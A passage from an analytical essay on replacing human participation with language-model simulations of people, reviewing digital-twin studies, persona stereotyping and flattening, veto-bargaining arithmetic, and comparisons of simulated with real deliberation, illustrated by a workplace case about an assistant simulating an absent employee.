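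Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* mainly stresses how politics changes the people who take part. It contrasts collecting preferences with forming citizens, who learn to govern themselves by making decisions together and living with the results. Ancient Athens filled its governing council by lot, although a few professional administrators could have decided faster. Alexis de Tocqueville, who travelled through America in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them for teaching people to take responsibility. By this reasoning, replacing juries with a simulation would be a loss even if it always reached the right verdict, because citizens would no longer have to answer for the decision.

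The history recounted in the essay shows the limits of this argument. Only about 10 to 12 per cent of the people under Athenian rule belonged to the political community, and their assembly once voted to slaughter the population of a whole city. The essay also concedes that modern states are too large for citizens to govern directly. Much of the participation that a simulation might replace does little to shape the people who take part. Replacing a five-minute opinion survey would take away hardly any civic experience, unlike abolishing juries, which demand much more of citizens.

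### What a perfect prediction would leave out

Suppose a future model could predict everything that Chloe and her colleagues would say. Invented facts, outdated opinions, Alice's optimism and the poor representation of minorities would no longer be objections. The model could even produce the statement that challenges the organisers' question, if they let it write statements. Accurate prediction would fix most of the faults that designers reported and all but one of Agnew and colleagues' practical obstacles. The exception is the lack of measures other than text, and fixing that would require a different kind of model.

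Even an accurate simulation would give Chloe no power. The company can override the simulated Chloe without consequences, but if it overrode the real one, she could complain, organise her colleagues or resign. The company also decides whether to run the simulation, what to ask and who sees the answer. Accurate simulation could even leave her worse off, because a company that can predict exactly when employees will revolt knows how far it can go without consulting them.

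She and David would also not understand each other any better, because they would never have talked. Brooke's objection about consent to cloning would remain too.

People who lose out from a decision might accept a simulated result if they knew that the model was accurate, but they could know this only if somebody kept comparing its predictions with what real people say. A simulation whose authority depends on such comparisons still needs some real participants.

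How much these losses matter depends on the decision. A designer who uses a simulated customer to choose between two button labels takes very little power from anyone and doesn't deprive customers of a chance to develop as citizens. An employer who uses simulated employees to set surveillance rules takes away a say that unions have fought for. The objections that would hold even if simulations were perfectly accurate therefore matter most when one side has power over the other, and the more powerful side is probably the one most tempted to use a cheap simulation.

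### When real participation is small or missing

Defenders of simulation can answer that people rarely get the kind of participation it is being compared with. Elmqvist and colleagues, who favour participation, cite research showing that most participation in AI development comes late, after developers have settled the basic design. They also cite a review that found most projects informed or consulted people but didn't make them partners or give them control.

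Turnout is also low. Small and colleagues describe a 2018 Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part. This 3 per cent turnout was at least ten times the usual rate for such a town. Large conversations may contain thousands of statements, but most participants vote on fewer than 100, so over 90 per cent of possible votes are never cast. Some groups also vote more than others.

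The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* says that President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France, the most notable attempt to answer democratic discontent through organised deliberation, appear to have failed. It argues that such assemblies treat the public as disinterested individuals who exchange reasons, and so neglect how people act as groups. A panel of separately written personas would have the same defect.

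Low and uneven turnout is a reason to use simulation only if the simulation is less skewed than the turnout. When Small and colleagues had Claude give its own votes on the Bowling Green statements, its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive of the town's two opinion groups. It also chose "pass" or "unsure" less often than that group did, even though it had no experience of living in the town. Giving a model the views of particular residents should reduce this bias, but the 63,000 residents who didn't take part hadn't supplied any views.

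Participation can also work better than it usually does. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a project that built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. They also describe a Danish project in which high-school teachers worked with researchers for several months, and students trained language models by labelling the emotions in texts such as Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. But the work took time that schools rarely have, and the community of teachers has not grown beyond the pilot school. Elmqvist and colleagues also think that no community can realistically take part in training the largest models, which may cost over a billion dollars. They concentrate on systems built on top of these models, which leaves many consequential decisions without any participation.

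Infants and people not yet born, like Chloe during her trip, may get no consideration unless somebody thinks on their behalf. Value-sensitive design has always begun with designers doing this thinking. Designers' intuitions about who matters have caused harm, so a simulated objection may be a useful check on those intuitions.

Critics can accept this and still ask why the affected person is absent. Organisations decide when to start consulting people. Chloe's employer had months to do so, but an organisation that waits until the week before a launch will have no time to consult anybody.

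Agnew and colleagues allow some substitutes. They suggest that participants help set a project's agenda and then supervise the models that stand in for them, with the power to object and seek redress. They add that some people may not want to take part, but that developers should ask them rather than assume this. Supervised substitutes may suit many people, since participants in Anthis and colleagues' study rated a discussion among agents nearly as fair as one they joined themselves.

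Chloe's employer could ask its staff the same question when it introduces the assistant. No rule they agree on will cover every emergency, but they could choose whether, in cases nobody foresaw, the assistant should simulate the absent person, ask a colleague that person has named, or leave the archive closed.

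## How accurately a model can stand in for a particular person

David's assistant can always get an answer from a model that plays Chloe, but whether the real Chloe would give the same answer depends partly on what the model has to predict. It might predict her answer to a survey question, such as whether employers should be allowed to search staff email. It might predict whether she would make a sacrifice, such as giving up part of her bonus to keep her archive closed. It might have to identify her interests, including those involving the letters from her doctor, or predict what she would concede in a negotiation, such as letting one trusted colleague look for one email thread.

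Researchers mostly test models on survey answers, which are easy to collect and score. A simulated negotiation depends more on what a person wants and what they would concede. Chloe might say in a survey that nobody should ever search an employee's email and still let a colleague find this thread, or she might call herself relaxed about privacy and refuse to allow the search.

### The 2024 interview study

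The best-known attempt to model individuals is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and instructed the model to answer as that person. They then compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey (a widely used survey of American attitudes), on a personality questionnaire, and in games played for real money.

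People don't always give the same answer twice, so participants answered again two weeks later. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the model matches 68 per cent, the model's normalised accuracy is 85 per cent. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put the original normalised result on the General Social Survey at 85 per cent. The plain share of correct answers would be considerably lower.

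Some of that score requires no knowledge of the person. In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues reported that choosing the most common answer to every question would be right 59.3 per cent of the time, while participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 75 per cent. A better measure is how far a model's raw accuracy rises from 59.3 towards 79.5 per cent.

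A model could score above even 79.5. Someone who would answer yes on four days out of five repeats their answer only 68 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted yes for them would be right 80 per cent of the time.

Peng and colleagues also objected that the data weren't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions. The later version removes questions that overlapped substantively with the interviews. The interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, one can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

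### Funhouse mirrors

Peng and colleagues gave digital twins a harder test, using a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other traits. They invited these people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies on topics including privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury goods, and 1,784 did. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers and asked it to answer the new questions as that person would. They then compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes.

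The researchers measured accuracy by how close a twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that misses by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers on each outcome, which shows whether people who scored higher than others tended to have twins that did too (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
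|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

All those answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. The correlation more than doubled, but remained about as weak as the one between height and intelligence.

Correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given more information about each person predicts 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still one point off for each. An organisation could use such a model to guess which employees would mind a search most. To predict whether Chloe would accept one, it needs to know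 how much she minds, not just that she minds more than David.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of the model that knew nothing than to those of their own human counterparts.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of the model that had only demographic facts.
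- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted both people and technology more than their counterparts did. They accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins knew too many facts and made too few of the usual mistakes in reasoning.

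A twin of Chloe with the same trust in technology would be too willing to let an AI assistant search her archive. The correlation was also lower on questions where people want to make a good impression, and twins seemed more likely to give the respectable answer. Chloe's real reason for refusing might be one she would be embarrassed to admit.

Better models alone may not fix this. The researchers tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the twins still performed modestly at best. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal information and up to 650 participants' actual answers to each new question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers evidently contained limited information about how people would respond in these studies.

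### What each source of information adds

The best results of 2026 are clearly better, at least for survey answers. Park and colleagues reran their simulations on Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several sources for building a persona.

| Source of the persona | Correct survey answers | Average error in money games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the sample's most common answer or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
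| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Giving the model a person's interview or survey record closes about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Giving it both closes two thirds. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2 per cent accuracy, closing nearly four fifths of the gap, after further training on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. But a designer can't train a model this way for a question that nobody has answered yet.

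Two of the distortions reversed when the simulations used both sources. These simulations matched the person 73 per cent of the time and matched a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. They were also closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype.

Demographic traits and a short self-description each added almost nothing. A life story that a model writes around such traits, like those Anthis and colleagues used for their simulated personas, may make a character more vivid but contains no further evidence about a real individual. Park and colleagues' interviews include a life story told by the person, which does contain such evidence. The interviews helped most with questions about background, work and religion, while survey records helped most with questions about attitudes.

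The interviews do not need to be long. Accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent when a random 80 per cent of each transcript was removed, and it was 68.7 per cent when a bullet-point summary replaced the transcript. Format seems to matter less than content. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household panel and found that raw past answers worked better than a narrative summary. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, gained about 1.2 percentage points over the raw answers by sorting them into who the person is, how they make decisions and what they value. Most of the gain came from the answers about values.

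Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the 2025 study. But their twins answered further questions from the same panel, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were tested on new studies. From someone's job, family and household, a model can infer a lot about their other answers to a household survey, but much less about how they would react to an unfamiliar request. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to the data behind the 2025 twins and found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information did not reliably change that.

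David's assistant would probably have Chloe's job title and David's description of her. Her email archive may be the richest record of what she values, but the assistant isn't allowed to open it.

### Choices, interests and concessions

Detailed personal information did not improve predictions in the money games, where participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The simulations were no more accurate than guessing the average choice (see the table). They stayed closer to the most profitable choice than people did, so a simulated Chloe may accept a profitable deal that the real Chloe would find insulting.

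A much larger dataset also suggests that personal details do little to help models predict people's choices. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Telling models a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results made almost no difference to how well they predicted that participant's responses. The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant made predictions slightly worse, and more so in newer models. Training on human choices improved predictions, so this decline may be fixable.

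*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained specifically to predict individuals. Its average accuracy across 29 domains was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general models. That is a large improvement, but 23 of the 29 domains are psychological or attitude questionnaires, so the result is stronger evidence about predicting people's answers than about predicting their choices.

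*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can state a particular person's objections. The data came from small groups in the UK, whose members each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the members criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write a member's criticism from that member's opinion and the draft. In one case, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger trained model made nearly the same point, while the smaller one only praised the draft.

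Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative is good if the group reaches an equivalent outcome, even if it doesn't reproduce the person's words. The trained models did well by this standard. Replacing people's criticisms with the models' versions had little or no effect on estimates of how much those people approved of the final statement. But the estimates came from another model, and the mediator tended to disregard criticisms that differed from the rest. If a mediator ignores Chloe's unusual objection anyway, a representative that omits it scores just as well. The same omission could decide the result of a negotiation where she can refuse.

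Even a correct list of someone's interests isn't enough to predict what they would settle for. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told negotiating agents what the other side valued. The agents modelled these preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get better deals.

Models also concede differently from people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o gained about as much as people, but by making conciliatory offers meant to win acceptance, while people tended to insist on fairness. In the sale negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides. Two small OpenAI models drifted towards $225,000, the seller's minimum, even when playing the seller. These models are old, but a simulated Chloe that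 negotiated this way would concede too much.

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about people's past bargaining improves a simulation. Players traded chips in groups of three, without knowing what the chips were worth to the others. The researchers built profiles from 144 players and used them to simulate games with new players and more types of chips. They scored how closely the spread of simulated results matched the spread in real games, on a scale where random moves would score 0 and another group of people would score about 100.

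The simulation scored 40.5 without profiles and 77.5 when given a single fact about each player, how large a package of chips they tended to trade. Complete profiles of up to 20 features reached only 53.1. A profile that gave only how much a player had to gain before accepting an offer made the simulation worse, although this seems the most useful thing to know about a negotiator. The profiles came from different people than the results, so even the score of 77.5 is evidence only that simulated groups resembled real groups. These experiments did not test whether a model can predict what a particular person would concede.

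### Ten parties with a veto

Suppose ten people must all accept a proposal, and a model predicts each person's answer correctly with probability 0.9. If its errors are independent, the chance that all ten predictions are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. At 0.98 per person, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would require almost 0.99 per person.

Mistakes about individuals are less likely to change the predicted result of a majority vote than of a vote in which everyone has a veto, where one mistake can be enough. If all ten people would accept, a model that is right about each person 90 per cent of the time will predict a majority in favour in more than 99 per cent of cases.

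A single model's errors are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the model is either right about everybody or wrong about everybody. All ten predictions would then be right 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than if the errors were independent, but all ten would be wrong the other 10 per cent of the time.

A model can also have high average accuracy without being able to predict who would refuse. If nine people in ten accept proposals of a certain kind, independently of one another, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time. But it predicts unanimous agreement in every group of ten, when at least one person would refuse in about 65 per cent of the groups.

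The size of the errors matters as well as their number. Imagine a proposal that benefits nine people by 2 points each and leaves the tenth 3 points worse off. One model estimates that all ten gain 2 points, so it is right about nine people and off by 5 points about the tenth. Another is off by half a point about everyone. Both have an average error of 0.5, but only the second predicts that the tenth person would lose, so the proposal is rejected under its estimates and approved under the first model's. In the earlier three-party example, a mistake about the person with the least to gain was also enough to change the choice.

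Models are prone to this kind of mistake because they tend to make people too average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire as specific people, using those people's social media posts. The models were more accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed close to the middle or were accurate at only one end. These were older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but the problem has not disappeared. In Park and colleagues' 2026 results, simulated survey answers from demographic personas had 70 per cent of the spread of people's real answers, and using interviews and surveys together raised this to 87 per cent.

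The missing 13 per cent may be tolerable in ordinary survey research, but in a negotiation with vetoes, the missing extremes may include the people who would refuse. An average over all answers would hardly change if the model missed the one employee in fifty who finds a search of her archive unthinkable. A developer testing a simulator for this purpose should therefore count how many real refusals it predicts, and how often someone refuses after it predicted a yes.

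## Stereotyping and lost variety when a model speaks for a group

David's assistant needs a prediction about one colleague. But an employer that sets company-wide rules for such assistants affects hundreds of people, and a simulation will probably represent them by group, with one persona for younger staff, another for disabled staff, and so on. The model often has little more than a group label to work from.

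A persona built from a label can misrepresent the group in three ways. The model may produce what outsiders say about the group instead of what members say about themselves (misportrayal). It may make the members too similar to one another (flattening). It may also treat one trait as the source of every opinion, for example by basing a person's views on banks, marriage and email entirely on their politics (over-determination).

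### Causes in training text and training methods

Misportrayal starts with the text that models are trained on. Writers rarely state their own age, race or disability, so a model gets little evidence about which group produced which text. When a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives an example from GPT-4. When it wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which probably has little to do with such a person's opinion of immigration.

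Wang and colleagues trace flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually comes next. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members write "yes" and 40 per cent write "no", and the model gives "yes" the probability p. Its average penalty is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has a penalty of 1.85. Predicting text therefore rewards a model for preserving the minority, provided the text reveals who belongs to the group.

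Much of the loss probably happens later, when developers train the model to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. Kang, Moon and colleagues argue in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) that this training replaces a mixture of voices with a single voice that is often liberal, professional and cautious.

Over-determination comes partly from prompts that give the model only a label to work from. But labels predict little about real people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. An accurate simulation would therefore produce widely different answers for people with the same label.

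Flattening can cause over-determination. Statisticians measure how much a trait explains with η² (eta squared), the variation between groups divided by the total variation. Suppose two equally large groups give average ratings of 4 and 6, so the variance between them is 1. If the variance within each group is 9, the trait explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If a model reduces the variance within each group to 1, the trait explains 50 per cent, even though the averages haven't changed.

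### Measuring caricature and misportrayal

Early work on persona simulation called the problem caricature. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 kinds of people, then measured caricature in two steps.

They first checked whether a simple classifier could tell a persona's responses from those of an unspecified "person". If it couldn't, they concluded there was no caricature. They then measured exaggeration by comparing the responses with two reference sets, a topic set in which the unspecified person writes about the topic and a persona set in which the persona writes without a topic. The words that distinguish these sets define a scale. Exaggeration is (s − a)/(b − a), where s, a and b are the average positions of the tested responses, the topic set and the persona set on that scale. A score of 0 means the responses resemble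 an ordinary discussion of the topic, and 1 means they resemble the persona talking about itself. GPT-4's nonbinary persona, for instance, turned a question about computers and electronics into one about identity.

In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was lower when the topic was specific, so an employer should ask personas about a particular rule on opening archives, not about "privacy at work". A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes, though, since the "woman" persona scored low while praising her new vacuum cleaner.

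Cheng and colleagues compared model output only with other model output. Wang and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) also collected answers from 3,200 human participants. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models on 16 American identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers collected 100 responses for each group from each source.

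To measure misportrayal, the researchers converted each response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. They then tested whether a model's responses were closer to the nearest member's response or to the nearest outsider's imitation. Five other measures compared wording, average distances and ratings on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues compared four models' answers with those of group members and outsiders on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per group for the question of what it is like to have that identity in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Wang and colleagues suspect that White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. On political questions,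 the resemblance to outsiders mostly disappeared for White people but remained for the other two groups, and it also appeared for women and Generation Z. It did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic. In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers hardly differed, so a model's resemblance to one or the other means less.

The flattening result was more uniform, with nearly every model giving less varied responses than people did for nearly every group across four measures of variety. In 100 responses, the two GPT models typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns and missed cases like that of the participant who uses both "he" and "they".

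Wang and colleagues also tried some simple remedies. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "a Black man" often brought its responses closer to those of group members, but this worked less well for White names. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random, produced gibberish before the responses became as varied as people's. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of responses, personas with random hobbies and pets did at least as well as demographic ones in most tests, so a designer looking for overlooked arguments has little reason to use identity labels.

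### Tests on newer models

These models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions from American and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 per cent among simulated ones. The typical gap between groups in Sonnet's answers was more than twice the real one, so flattening within groups can't account for all of the distortion. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

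Other studies found that labels have too little influence. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, and political ideology explained at most 0.5 per cent of the variation in their moral judgements. The study had no human answers to those questions, so ideology may explain little of the variation among people too. The number of attributes may also matter, since Chen and colleagues specified only five or seven. A designer can't know in advance whether a label will turn a persona into a caricature or have hardly any effect. If it has hardly any effect, separate personas for separate groups add little.

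Some results suggest improvement. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found that the answers of two models, Phi and Qwen, varied as much as people's or more when the models played Mexicans or Chileans rating friendly feelings, though models generally still used fewer answer categories than people. Chen and colleagues got better overall results when they asked a model how likely each simulated respondent was to choose each answer, instead of asking for a single answer. On the American questions, the combined distributions were close to the real ones, but the models still exaggerated how much respondents' traits explain their answers.

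The remaining errors vary across groups and questions. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially in the Middle East. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that adding demographic traits barely changed most of the models' answers to an American survey, but badly distorted the answers to a few questions and the answers for underrepresented subgroups.

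### A group that splits 60 to 40

Suppose an employer simulates negotiations with its staff about when an AI assistant may open an absent colleague's archive. One proposal requires only a manager's approval. Sixty per cent of the staff would accept this because they want projects to finish on time. The other 40 per cent would refuse, some because their archives contain complaints about that same manager. The designer creates ten staff personas, and all ten give the majority view, so the transcript shows unanimous agreement to a rule that 40 per cent of the staff would reject.

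The unanimity alone should make the designer suspicious. If the employer picked ten real employees at random, the chance of all ten accepting would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

The missing objection also affects which alternatives receive fair consideration. Suppose the other option is to let each employee choose a trusted colleague to do any search, and the gains over having no agreement are as follows.

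| Rule | Employer | Staff majority (60%) | Staff minority (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager approves the search | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| A chosen colleague does the search | 4 | 2 | 1 |

A simulation that treats the staff as one party with the majority's interests calculates Nash products of 5 × 3 = 15 for the first rule and 4 × 2 = 8 for the second, so it picks the first. But the first rule leaves the minority worse off than with no agreement, so the bargaining standard excludes it.

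An accurate average for the staff doesn't reliably solve this. The average gain from the first rule is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, which gives a product of 5. The second rule's average gain of 1.6 gives a product of 6.4, so the second rule wins. But if the majority gained 4 from the first rule instead of 3, the average would rise to 1.6 and the product to 8, and the first rule would win again even though it still left the minority worse off. The designer has to treat the minority as a separate party, which requires knowing that it exists. Splitting the staff in two also gives them two factors in the product against the employer's one, so the designer has to decide how to weight the factors.

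Simulations built on real data can be just as wrong. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) turned Turkish survey respondents into separate characters, based on their demographic traits and their answers about values, and predicted their votes in a past national election. The largest party won 88 per cent of the simulated vote, compared with 42.6 per cent in the actual election.

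People's views on disputed terms may be the hardest to simulate, and those are the terms they mostly negotiate about. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that persona prompts work less well when people's opinions diverge than when they largely agree.

### What the remedies cost

A designer can replace the label with a life story. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced a method in which a model invents many life stories and the designer picks those that fit the population. Kang and colleagues extended it with a simulated interview. They used base models, which haven't yet been trained to be helpful chatbots, and a second model rejected contradictory answers. The stories averaged about 2,500 tokens. On questions about how American partisans see their own and the other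 party, the method brought the distribution of answers up to 87 per cent closer to the human one.

Backstories take considerable work to produce. Kang and colleagues generated about 40,000 stories and then surveyed the characters to find out who they were. *Anamnesis* (2026), an open platform with a ready-made database, saves others some of this work. But the stories are invented, so a character's objection to a search is no evidence that any employee shares it. The benefit of backstories may also depend on the model. In Özkan's tests, conditioning on a backstory made the simulated answers less accurate and less varied.

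Sampling more members of each group takes only computing time, but it helps only if the model produces members who differ. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, and the personas still varied less than people do. If each staff persona gives the majority view with probability 0.88, ten of them will be unanimous about 28 per cent of the time, rising to about 90 per cent if the probability is 0.99.

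Asking the model for the whole distribution of opinion takes a single request and would at least show that the staff might be split. But Özkan found that this made answers too varied instead of too uniform. A distribution also doesn't explain why the minority objects, and a negotiator needs that reason to find a term the minority could accept.

Stated interests can supply some of those reasons. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds personas from real respondents' answers about their values instead of from identity labels. In Özkan's tests, adding five such answers to a persona improved predictions of ten other attitudes by about three points out of 100. This method requires someone to collect the answers, and employees may not want their employer to have them.

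The answers also have to cover whatever decides the issue. The characters in Özkan's election had real values from a survey, but the survey left out the party and candidate loyalties that decided people's votes. Similarly, a survey about privacy would miss the 40 per cent if it had no question about whether staff trust their manager.

Members of the group can review the personas before the negotiation or the transcript after it. This takes their time, and there must be enough reviewers to make it likely that any minority is included. Six randomly chosen employees have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from a 40 per cent minority. For the same chance with a 5 per cent minority, the employer would need 59. A reviewer from the minority must also feel free to object, which is difficult if the manager reads the comments. Members can also misjudge their own group. *Free-form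 Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) cites research showing that American partisans underestimate the variety of views within their own party.

Review is also the remedy closest to real participation, because an employer that has gathered 59 employees to check a simulation could ask them about the rule directly.

### Whether human proxies do better

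Defenders of simulation can reply that the usual alternative is a consultant or manager guessing what the staff want, and that people stereotype too. Wang and colleagues describe an example from the history of advocacy, in which parents and carers who spoke for autistic people pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodation and less stigma.

Direct comparisons suggest that models have exaggerated more than ordinary people do. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, used a national survey that asked Americans for their own position on issues such as health insurance and for the positions of the two parties. They had six models estimate the parties' positions as well. They modelled an estimate as

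estimate = own side's true average + γ × (own side's average − other side's average)

so γ is 0 for an accurate estimate and grows with exaggeration. If Republicans really averaged 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 4, a γ of 0.5 would put the Republicans at 5.5. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for Gemini, and every model exceeded the human figure, though the values varied widely between questions. Part of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because the question was about the party and a party can be more extreme than its supporters. But this applies to people's estimates as well as the models'.

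Zhao and colleagues used abstract art and inkblots, about which no group has a standard opinion. People described what they saw, and others predicted what members of a group, such as Republicans or Democrats, would see. A classifier could identify people's group from their own descriptions little better than chance. It was right 57 to 79 per cent of the time with people's predictions, so people imagined differences that barely existed. With GPT-4o mini's predictions, it was right 71 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. Both the people and the models had been told, falsely, that research had found such differences.

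Both experiments used models that are now old. A warning can also reduce the problem. When Jeoung and colleagues explained this kind of stereotyping to GPT-4 before asking about the parties, one measure of exaggeration fell by about three quarters, although it rose for a small Llama model. The human participants were members of the general public with no special knowledge of the groups they described. Neither experiment tested anyone like a union representative who has heard the staff's complaints for years and would probably know about the problem with the manager.

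## How simulated deliberation compares with a real public's

Discussion might correct some of these faults. If one simulated employee brings up the complaints about the manager, the others might turn against letting that manager approve searches, as real colleagues could. But the employer can rely on this only if simulated people change their minds roughly as real people do. Researchers can test that by comparing simulated discussions with real ones.

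In a detailed 2026 study, Jang and colleagues at KAIST and Seoul National University set two conditions for a simulation that stands in for a real public. The agents' opinions must match the population's, including the differences between demographic groups, and the agents must influence one another's views through what they say. They tested both conditions on Korean policy questions with six language models, then compared the models with a real citizens' panel on nuclear power.

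### Simulated Koreans and national surveys

For the first condition, the researchers used 640 ready-made Korean personas with life stories, spread evenly across sex, age, education and region. Their main model, GPT-6-sol, answered eight questions as each persona, choosing between two positions each time. They then compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each.

Within demographic groups, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the share of real respondents by an average of 29 percentage points. The personas also agreed with one another far more than real respondents did. Nearly all of them preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents.

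The model also did poorly at predicting which groups would be more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties, about as well as a coin toss. For example, when asked whether to punish environmental damage or rely on voluntary efforts, personas over 60 were the least keen on punishment, while real people over 60 were slightly keener on it than real people under 30.

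Individual differences mostly disappeared too. On three of the original survey questions, which had eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people from the same category. The researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer, which encourages uniformity, but a setting that allowed more random variation left the average gap from the surveys unchanged.

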